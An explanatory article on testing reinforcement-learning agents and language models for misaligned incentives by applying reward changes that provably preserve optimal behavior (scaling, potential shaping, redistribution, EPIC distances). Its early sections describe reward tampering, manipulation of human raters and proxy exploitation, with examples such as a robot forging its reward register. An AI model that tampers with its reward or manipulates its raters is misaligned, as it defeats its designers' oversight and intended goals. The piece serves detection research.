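# Testing AI agents for misaligned incentives with reward changes that should not alter behavior

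## Rewards, policies and the idea of the test

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. Developers use this method to train game players, robots and large language models. For language models, the rewards often come from human ratings. Designers specify what they want through the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each step. If the rule is slightly wrong, or if the agent can tamper with the system that applies it, the agent may receive high rewards for behavior that nobody wanted.

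Watching the agent does not always show whether this has happened, because good and bad behavior can look alike. Some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, provably leave the best way to act unchanged. One possible check is to make such a change and see whether the agent's behavior changes. If it does, something about the agent is not as its designer assumed. No standard test of this kind seems to exist yet, though reinforcement learning theory, decision theory and software testing each supply a part of it.

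### A robot with two routes

The usual model of such an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as a list of six things: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, the probabilities of starting in each state, a reward function R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.)

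In a made-up example, a delivery robot starts every run at a loading dock and has to bring a parcel to an office. It can go through a corridor, which always gets it there in three steps, or a courtyard, which takes only two. The gate at the far end of the courtyard is open on three runs out of four, and if it is shut, the run ends with the parcel undelivered. The robot gets a reward of 10 for the step that reaches the office and 0 for every other step. The discount is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step the robot waits.

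The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a run:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

For the corridor, that comes to 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. For the courtyard, it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut, which averages to 0.75 × 9 = 6.75.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. J(π) denotes the expected return of a policy π, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J. Here, that means taking the corridor. There can be more than one optimal policy. If the gate were open on nine runs out of ten, the courtyard would be worth 8.1, the same as the corridor, and the robot could take either route, or toss a coin to choose, and still act optimally.

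### Three misaligned incentives

The robot's designer wants parcels delivered, but the robot receives only a number as its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. On their account, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. An incentive is misaligned, then, when the agent can raise its observed reward by doing something that does not serve the intended one. This depends on the agent's situation, so an agent can have a misaligned incentive and never act on it because it has not discovered how to get the extra reward.

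Reward tampering means altering the process that computes or delivers the reward. The robot would be tampering if it wrote a 10 into the memory register that holds its reward and left the parcel at the dock. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

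Manipulation of feedback means influencing the people who supply the reward so that they rate the agent higher. For example, a robot might pester the receptionist until she gives it five stars. Everitt and colleagues also report a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more "likes". They count this as a form of tampering, assuming that the intended task was to serve useful content. It is still useful to distinguish manipulation of feedback from other tampering, because the agent alters a person's judgment while the machinery that records the reward may be working perfectly.

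In proxy exploitation, the agent scores well on an imperfect stand-in for the intended reward (the proxy reward) while doing badly on the intended reward, without any interference. The designer used the proxy because they could not write down the intended reward. The best-known case is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the cleaning robot's proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two. By the proxy, cleaning only the attic (1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0), so the owner gets one clean room instead of two. The paper formally defines two reward functions as "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order,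 so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Some omissions are harmless by this standard. For example, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking.

This standard is very strict, though. When all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy passes only if it ranks them exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards values every policy equally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that real proxies can meet. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the intended reward under some ordinary "base" policy, and it defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the intended reward lower than under the base policy. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate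 the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as all the cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down when average speed is optimized hard enough.

The boundaries between the three are blurry. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward function could in principle penalize every form of tampering, provided the effects show up in the state. They also mention a robot that fooled the model that scored it by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. This could count as exploiting a flawed proxy (the camera image) or as tampering with the reward function's input. The distinction is still useful to testers because it identifies where the undeserved reward enters, which determines which changes to the reward could disrupt it.

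### From doubled rewards to a test

Double every reward in the robot's world. The corridor is now worth 16.2 and the courtyard 13.5, and the corridor still wins. This has nothing to do with the particular numbers. The return is a sum of rewards with fixed weights, so multiplying every reward by a constant c multiplies the return of every run by c, and with it the expected return of every policy:

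J_cR(π) = c · J_R(π)

For any positive c, whichever policy came first still comes first. (The constant does have to be positive. With c = −1 the courtyard wins, since −6.75 is more than −8.1.)

We call a change like this behavior-preserving. A reward-invariance test applies the change and checks whether the agent behaves as before. If the agent maximizes expected return under the reward function that the tester changed, and finds the best policy both before and after the change, its behavior should stay the same unless several policies are tied for best. If its behavior changes and ties don't explain it, at least one of those assumptions is false. The result doesn't show which one, because poor learning can change behavior just as a misaligned incentive can.

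A third option at the dock shows how doubling the reward could expose a misaligned incentive. The robot can open a maintenance panel (one step) and write a 10 into its reward register (a second step), which ends the run. This is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 8.1 for an honest delivery, so a robot that has found the panel will stop delivering parcels. If the tester then doubles the reward that the office sends out, to 20, delivering by the corridor is worth 16.2 while the forged entry is still worth 9, and the robot goes back to delivering. A robot that optimized only the office's reward would not have changed its behavior. This robot's effective objective, meaning what it in fact optimizes, was the number in the register. If the tester had instead doubled whatever number came out of the register, the forgery would have been worth 18 against 16.2, and the robot's behavior would not have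 changed. In this toy case anyone can see that the parcels are not arriving, but the hope is that the same shift would show up where nobody can judge the behavior by eye.

### Utilities without a unit or a zero

Decision theorists worked out a version of this freedom in the 1940s. They measure how much a person values an outcome by a number, its utility, and the scale is partly arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveler who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4, and if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Each utility on the second scale is four times the corresponding utility on the first, plus one, and no choice the traveler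 makes could be evidence for one scale over the other.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result. It concerns preferences over lotteries that satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
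- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse the preference between them.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them as maximizing expected utility, and u is unique up to positive affine changes, which have the form u′ = a·u + b with a greater than 0. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so these changes leave the ranking of lotteries the same.

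A reward change that keeps the outcomes in the same order can still change which action is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying an umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Changing the three utilities to 2, 4 and 8 keeps their order, but taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Similarly, cubing all the delivery robot's returns makes the courtyard (0.75 × 729, about 547) better than the corridor (about 531). A tester who applied such a change and saw the robot switch routes would have learned nothing about its incentives.

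Utility applies to a whole outcome, while reward applies to a single step, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to rewards. Multiplying every reward by a multiplies every return by a, just as in the theorem. But adding 1 to every reward does not add the same b to every return, because the corridor takes three steps and the courtyard takes two. In their 2023 paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues prove that positive affine changes of the return correspond to positive scaling of the reward together with potential shaping, as long as the potential function Φ has the same value at every starting state. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is a function of the state. Apart from these changes, only the rewards for steps the agent can never reach can vary freely.

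The theorem covers agents that satisfy the axioms, and people often violate them. In the Allais paradox, many people choose one lottery from each of two pairs in a way that violates the independence axiom, so their choices do not maximize the expected value of any utility function. A trained agent need not satisfy the axioms either.

### Checking relations instead of answers

Software testers have long had to test programs without knowing the right output. They call a mechanism that can tell right outputs from wrong ones an oracle, and many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around this in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way links. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the path is the shortest. But a tester can swap the start and end and run the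 program again, and the distance must be the same. If it differs, the program has a bug, and the tester can tell this without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues note that the path itself may differ, because two paths can tie. The robot's tie between corridor and courtyard calls for the same allowance.

Testers now call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a necessary property that relates several inputs and their outputs, so that a violation indicates a fault even when nobody can judge any single output. The reward-invariance test fits this definition if the training process is treated as the program, the reward function as its input and the resulting policy as its output. The metamorphic relation is then that doubling the reward function should yield an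 equally good policy.

Researchers have already applied metamorphic relations to reinforcement learning, but mostly by changing the world the agent acts in and leaving the reward alone. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) relates states to actions. For example, if a Pac-Man agent has learned a good move in one position, it should make the mirrored move in the mirrored position. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spaceship-landing agent that should use more thrust when the tester doubles gravity.

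Gross and colleagues also stress that breaking a metamorphic relation shows a program is faulty, but satisfying one does not show that it is correct. This is a serious limitation for rewards. In the boat race, the boat that circles for power-ups was maximizing a flawed reward, so doubling all the points would give it no reason to stop.

A failed check can also mislead. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes a manual review of 937 violations, of which only around 60% were real faults. Most of the rest came from limits of the method when applied to language, where a rewording meant to preserve meaning sometimes changes it. Doubling a reward function is more reliable in this respect because it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But the proof applies to an agent that finds the best policy, and whether a given trained agent comes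 close enough for the test to work is an empirical question.

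## Reward changes that leave behavior the same

Doubling the rewards is the simplest change that preserves behavior. A tester can also add rewards, move them from one outcome to another, or rewrite most of the reward function without changing the best policy. More drastic changes require the tester to know more about the environment to avoid altering that policy. A change that has no effect on an agent that always takes the best action can still shift the behavior of one that chooses partly at random, as language models usually do.

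### Scaling and constants

Scaling the reward by any positive constant, like doubling it, preserves the ranking of policies but changes the gaps between them. The delivery robot's corridor is worth 1.35 more than its courtyard, and 2.7 more after doubling. An agent that always takes the better route behaves the same whatever the size of the gap, but other agents respond to it.

Now add a constant c to every reward instead. If a run goes on forever, its return gains

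c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the discounted return by c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. The increase is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds only if runs never end, so it doesn't apply to the delivery robot's short trips.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add rewards to guide a slow learner, a practice known as reward shaping, but these rewards can encourage unintended behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider with a bonus for driving toward the goal and no penalty for driving away, and the rider circled near the starting point.

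Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard remedy, potential shaping. It pays the agent for the change in the potential Φ from one state to the next:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's lecture slides (2016) show the effect in a simplified bicycle problem without discounting. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1. The rider then gains 1 by going forward and back again, and does best by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal. Suppose the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without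 a bonus.

The general proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. The shaping reward at step t counts for γᵗ in the return, so over the first three steps the agent collects

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

The potential of each state along the way appears twice, with a plus when the agent arrives and a minus when it leaves. After T steps only the two ends remain:

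γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀), where G is the run's return before shaping and G′ is its return after. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount.

A made-up world with three states shows the cancellation in numbers. The agent starts in A, moves once to B or C, and then stays there. The discount factor is 0.5, and the arbitrarily chosen potentials are Φ(A) = 3, Φ(B) = −2 and Φ(C) = 6.

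| Step | Original reward | Shaping reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.5 × (−2) − 3 = −4 | −4 |
| B to B | 2 | 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1 | 3 |
| A to C | 1 | 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 0 | 1 |
| C to C | 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 6 = −3 | −3 |

Under the original rewards, going to B is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + … = 2, and going to C is worth 1. Under the new rewards, the first step toward B gives −4, but the later rewards are worth 3, so going to B is worth −4 + 3 = −1. Going to C is worth 1 − 3 = −2. Both values have fallen by 3, which is Φ(A), so B is still ahead by 1.

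The same cancellation works from any state along the way. Let Q(s, a) stand for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterward. Shaping turns it into Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in that state. As the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) point out, this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. A policy that was 0.1 short of the best possible return is still 0.1 short after shaping. This is useful to a tester because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

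Adding a constant turns out to be a special case. Give every state the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ). The shaping reward for every step is then

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c

and the return changes by −Φ(s₀) = c/(1 − γ), in agreement with the sum above. The constant bonus also clears up a common misreading. Potential shaping can pay the agent at every step of a loop, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out. It just cannot make looping more profitable, compared with the alternatives, than it was before.

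The potential can even change while the agent is learning. Bahrpeyma cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, in which the shaping reward at step t is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). The terms still cancel when summed because each state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. They stop cancelling if the training software stores old steps and later recomputes only one of the two terms with a newer potential.

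### Moving reward between outcomes

The reward for a step can depend on where the step ends. When the delivery robot tries the courtyard gate, it gets 10 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut, an average of 7.5. Any other pair of rewards with the same average leaves the courtyard worth 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, and the robot still prefers the corridor. In their 2023 paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues name this S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. It covers every change that keeps the average reward

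E[R(s, a, S′)]

the same for each state s and action a. Steps that can never happen have no weight in the average, so their rewards can be anything.

In an extreme case, a tester could give the robot 0 for getting through the gate and 30 for finding it shut. The average reward is still 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, so the robot's behavior doesn't change. But if the gate starts to stick and is shut on half of all runs, the courtyard is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 under the original rewards and 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 under the redistributed ones. The second figure is well above the corridor's 8.1, so the robot would choose the courtyard for the chance of finding the gate shut.

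Skalse and colleagues prove that the damage has no limit. Take any list of average rewards, one for each state and action. Some redistribution that is harmless under the old probabilities will produce exactly those averages wherever the probabilities have changed. A tester who redistributes reward therefore needs the exact probabilities, which a simulator can supply and the physical world usually cannot. Potential shaping needs none of this, since the cancellation works for whatever states the agent happens to visit. (If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.)

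### Everything that keeps the optimal policy

For one fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues also describe the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. A new reward function R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one, R₁, if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is the value of state s under the new rewards. To build such a change, a tester picks any Ψ at all, sets the rewards so that each optimal action achieves Ψ(s) exactly, and lets every other action fall short by as much or as little as they like.

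In the three-state world, the simplest choice is Ψ = 0 everywhere. The tester gives a reward of 0 for moving to B and for staying in B or C, and −1 for moving to C. Changing the −1 to −1,000 or −0.001 would still leave B as the best choice from A.

To use this freedom, the tester must already know the optimal action in every state. A tester who knows that can judge the agent's behavior directly and has little need for a test. These reward changes are still useful for checking the test itself in small worlds that a computer can solve.

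Potential shaping can produce one member of this set. Let Φ(s) = V*(s), the best return available from s. In the three-state world, V* is 2 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. The shaped reward is then 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 for moving from A to B, 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 for moving from A to C, and 0 for staying in B or C. An agent that looks only one step ahead would now act optimally. In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) study algorithms that repeatedly adjust the rewards, without altering the underlying problem, until the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best one in the long run.

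### What is safe in every environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward other than potential shaping may change which policies are optimal. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a similar result about harmless changes in 1975, but the converse came in 1999.

The reasoning behind this result is easiest to see in a version from *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), which proves that an added reward F is potential shaping, with a bounded potential, exactly when it adds up to the same total along any two endless runs from the same starting state. So if F is not of this form, some two runs from the same starting state have different totals, say 5 and 3. Suppose the agent can choose between these runs, and the original reward function puts the second ahead by 1. Adding F puts the first ahead by 1, so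 the agent switches to the first run.

Jenner and colleagues show that knowing which steps are impossible in an environment usually doesn't make more bonuses safe. A tester may know, for example, that a robot on a grid cannot jump diagonally or teleport. If the tester knows nothing else, potential shaping is still the only safe addition, provided the environment could be one in which the agent controls where it goes. More precisely, whenever a state might lead to either of two next states, there must be two different actions, one that might lead to the first and another that might lead to the second.

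The converse means that no bonus other than potential shaping is guaranteed to leave behavior the same in all environments. Another bonus can still do so in a particular environment, and Bahrpeyma warns against reading the converse as ruling this out. Redistribution, for example, is harmless as long as the probabilities stay fixed. A tester can rely on a proof for potential shaping, but any other added reward needs a separate check in the environment at hand.

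### Agents that do not always take the best action

All of this assumes the agent maximizes expected return. Many agents act partly at random, either because their designers want them to explore or because the training method rewards variety. Two standard models describe such agents.

A Boltzmann-rational agent can take any action but is more likely to take better ones. Its probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(A*(s, a)/α). The advantage A*(s, a) is the return from taking a minus the best available return, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterward. The temperature α sets how random the agent's choices are. An entropy-regularized agent maximizes its return plus a bonus, weighted by α, for the entropy (randomness) of its choices. Its action probabilities follow a similar formula, but the returns include future bonuses.

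Both kinds of agent respond to the size of the gap between two actions, so doubling the rewards changes what they do. Suppose the delivery robot were Boltzmann-rational with α = 1. The courtyard's advantage is 6.75 − 8.1 = −1.35, so the robot takes the corridor with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.35), or 79%. Doubling the rewards changes the advantage to −2.7 and raises the probability to 94%. A tester who expected no change would see a large one even though nothing is wrong with the robot. Doubling α along with the rewards would have kept the probability at 79%.

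Potential shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes that preserve either kind of random policy.

Scaling the reward preserves preferences over lotteries of runs, but potential shaping preserves them only if the potential is equal at all starting states. Shaping lowers each run's return by the potential of its starting state. A robot cannot choose that state, but a lottery can mix runs with different starts. Redistribution does not preserve these preferences. For example, with a reward of 0 for an open gate and 30 for a shut one, a certain failure is worth more than a certain delivery.

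The table combines three of their theorems with the special case of a constant bonus. "Can change" means the reward change is not safe in general, although it may be harmless in particular cases.

| Change to the reward function | Optimal policy | Boltzmann-rational policy | Entropy-regularized policy | Preferences over lotteries of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
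| Adding a constant, if runs never end | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same | Same if Φ is equal at all starting states |
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Any change to steps the agent can never reach | Same in every state it can reach | Same in every state it can reach | Same in every state it can reach | Same |

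("Optimal policy" here means the set of all optimal policies, or one that gives every optimal action some chance.)

A tester who doesn't know which kind of agent they have should therefore prefer potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Apart from changes to steps that never occur, it is the only family in the table that is safe in all four columns. Doubling the reward, the most obvious test, is a poor choice for an agent that acts partly at random, unless the tester can adjust the temperature to match. The same theorems limit what an observer can infer about a reward function from behavior, because observing behavior can't distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behavior.

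Real agents may fit none of the columns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a large body of evidence that people do not discount the future at a constant rate and are often sensitive to risk. Discounting matters a great deal for potential shaping. Suppose the tester computes the shaping rewards with γ, but the agent in fact discounts by δ. The algebra of the telescoping sum (no published theorem is needed) then leaves a remainder:

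−Φ(s₀) + (γ − δ) · [Φ(s₁) + δΦ(s₂) + δ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The part in brackets depends on the route, so shaping can change what the agent prefers. In an extreme case, an agent in the three-state world has δ = 0 and cares only about the next reward. Under the original rewards, it moves to C, which gives 1, instead of B, which gives 0. After shaping with Φ = V*, B gives 0 and C gives −1, so it moves to B. Its choice changes because it is more shortsighted than the tester assumed, not because it has tampered with anything or exploited a flawed proxy.

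The theorems also cover only finished policies, not how a learner reaches them. In 2003, Wiewiora worked out how shaping affects learning in Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a running estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. By Bahrpeyma's account, a learner that starts from estimates of zero and receives shaping rewards behaves just like an unshaped learner that starts from estimates of Φ(s), as long as it picks actions by comparing their estimates. The potential can therefore speed up learning, or slow it down if it is misleading. This equivalence is not guaranteed with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, made shaping work measurably better.

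### Language models with a drift penalty

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually penalize it for drifting too far from a reference model, typically the same model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the ratings are reliable, and keeps its responses varied. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

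E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y and β is the price of drifting. The KL divergence measures the drift. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the trained model gives.

The best policy follows from a short argument. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot gain anything. So the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must be the same for every response to a given prompt. Solving for π gives

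π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their training method on this formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets it as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the rewards as the evidence.

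Adding a constant f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the policy the same, because it multiplies both the numerator of the formula and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Developers already make changes of this kind, for instance when they shift rewards to average zero.

Scaling the rewards changes the trained model's behavior. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1, training gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. Doubling the rewards raises this to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Scaling can also change which response is more likely. If the better response has only a 20% chance under the reference model, training raises that to 40% with the original rewards and 65% with doubled rewards, so it becomes the more likely response only when the rewards are doubled.

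Doubling the penalty weight β along with the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows why by dividing the whole objective by the reward scale, which leaves only the ratio of the penalty to that scale. If β stays fixed, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty, and reward scale stops mattering only in the limit of no penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model can produce. These formulas describe the exact optimum, which training methods only approximate.

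Direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, skips the separate reward function and trains the model straight from people's choices between pairs of responses. It still has a matching notion of equivalent rewards. Two reward functions r and r′ belong to the same class if

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. The paper proves that rewards in the same class lead to the same optimal policy under the drift penalty. They also predict the same human choices, because the method assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Doubling falls outside the class on both counts. By the assumed formula, a rater prefers a response with reward 1 to one with reward 0 on 73% of occasions, and doubling the rewards would predict 88%.

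A language model produces its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so each token can also count as a step with its own reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, take this view. The state is the text so far, there is no discounting, and the equivalence class grows to include potential shaping:

r′(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a whole response, the added terms telescope to Φ(finished text) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero for every finished text, this equals −Φ(prompt), which is constant for each prompt, as in the earlier class. A tester can therefore add reward for some tokens and subtract it for others, in a pattern that looks like strong encouragement to write in a certain way, without changing the best policy.

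## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A tester who plans to change a reward function needs to check that the new version does not change the best behavior. One way is to calculate the distance between the two functions, using a measure that equals zero for every behavior-preserving change. Researchers have proposed several such measures since 2020, mostly to evaluate reward functions learned from data.

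### Why subtraction misleads

The obvious measure subtracts one reward function from the other, entry by entry, and takes the root mean square of the differences. In a made-up world, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen or stays where it is at each step of an endless task, with a discount of 0.5. The reward function R gives 4 for going from the hall to the kitchen and 0 for every other step, so the best policy is to go back and forth. Doubling R and adding potential shaping, with a potential of 0 for the hall and 8 for the kitchen, leaves the best policy unchanged but gives a root-mean-square difference from R of 6. The difference is only 4 for −R, which ranks every pair of policies the opposite way.

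Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the error can be arbitrarily large in either direction. Multiplying R by a large enough positive constant moves it arbitrarily far from the original R without changing how it ranks policies. Shrinking R and −R toward zero brings them arbitrarily close together, even though they still rank policies in opposite orders.

A tester could instead train an agent on each reward function and compare what the agents do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and give three reasons to avoid it. Training takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. The agent can also behave well despite an error in the reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third.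 The agent still goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

They want a pseudometric, which is like an ordinary distance except that it can be zero for two functions that are not identical. It is still symmetric, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues named their measure Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes any potential shaping, by converting each reward function to a canonical form:

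C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from distributions the tester chooses. The formula starts with the reward for the step, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, then subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where it starts and γ times the overall average. Shaping raises the reward for entering a high-potential state and lowers the average reward for leaving it by a matching amount, so the two effects cancel.

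In the two-room world, both rooms are equally likely and staying put counts as a step. The average reward under R is 2 for steps from the hall, 0 for steps from the kitchen, and 1 overall. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. For the doubled and shaped copy, the three averages are 6, −6 and 0, so the canonical reward for the same step is 12 − 3 − 6 − 0 = 3.

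| Step | R | Doubled and shaped copy | Canonical form of R | Canonical form of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Hall to kitchen | 4 | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |

The shaping has gone, and only the doubling is left. EPIC removes that too, by measuring how closely the two canonical forms correlate over a sample of steps (the coverage distribution). If ρ is the Pearson correlation, the distance is

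D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Here ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. For R and −R, ρ is −1 and the distance is 1. Two unrelated reward functions have a correlation near 0 and a distance of about 0.7.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the harm from optimizing the wrong reward function. The harm is the regret, meaning the return, as measured by R₁, that an agent gives up by following the best policy for R₂ (π₂) instead of the best policy for R₁ (π₁):

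J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ)

‖R₁‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the rewards. K is large enough that, at any time, the probability of either policy taking a given step is at most K times that step's probability in the coverage distribution. The bound holds in any environment where this is true, including untested ones.

The bound is loose, though. In the two-room world, with all four steps equally likely in the sample, K is 4, the size of R is 2, and the right-hand side is 256 times the distance. The best possible return from the hall is about 5.3, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.02.

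### How well EPIC did in experiments

In a 3 × 3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that look quite different but are rescaled and shaped versions of each other, and found an EPIC distance of 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27 even though they have the same optimal policy when every move goes as planned. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 reward to stay away from a penalty of 4. Training an agent in the grid without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

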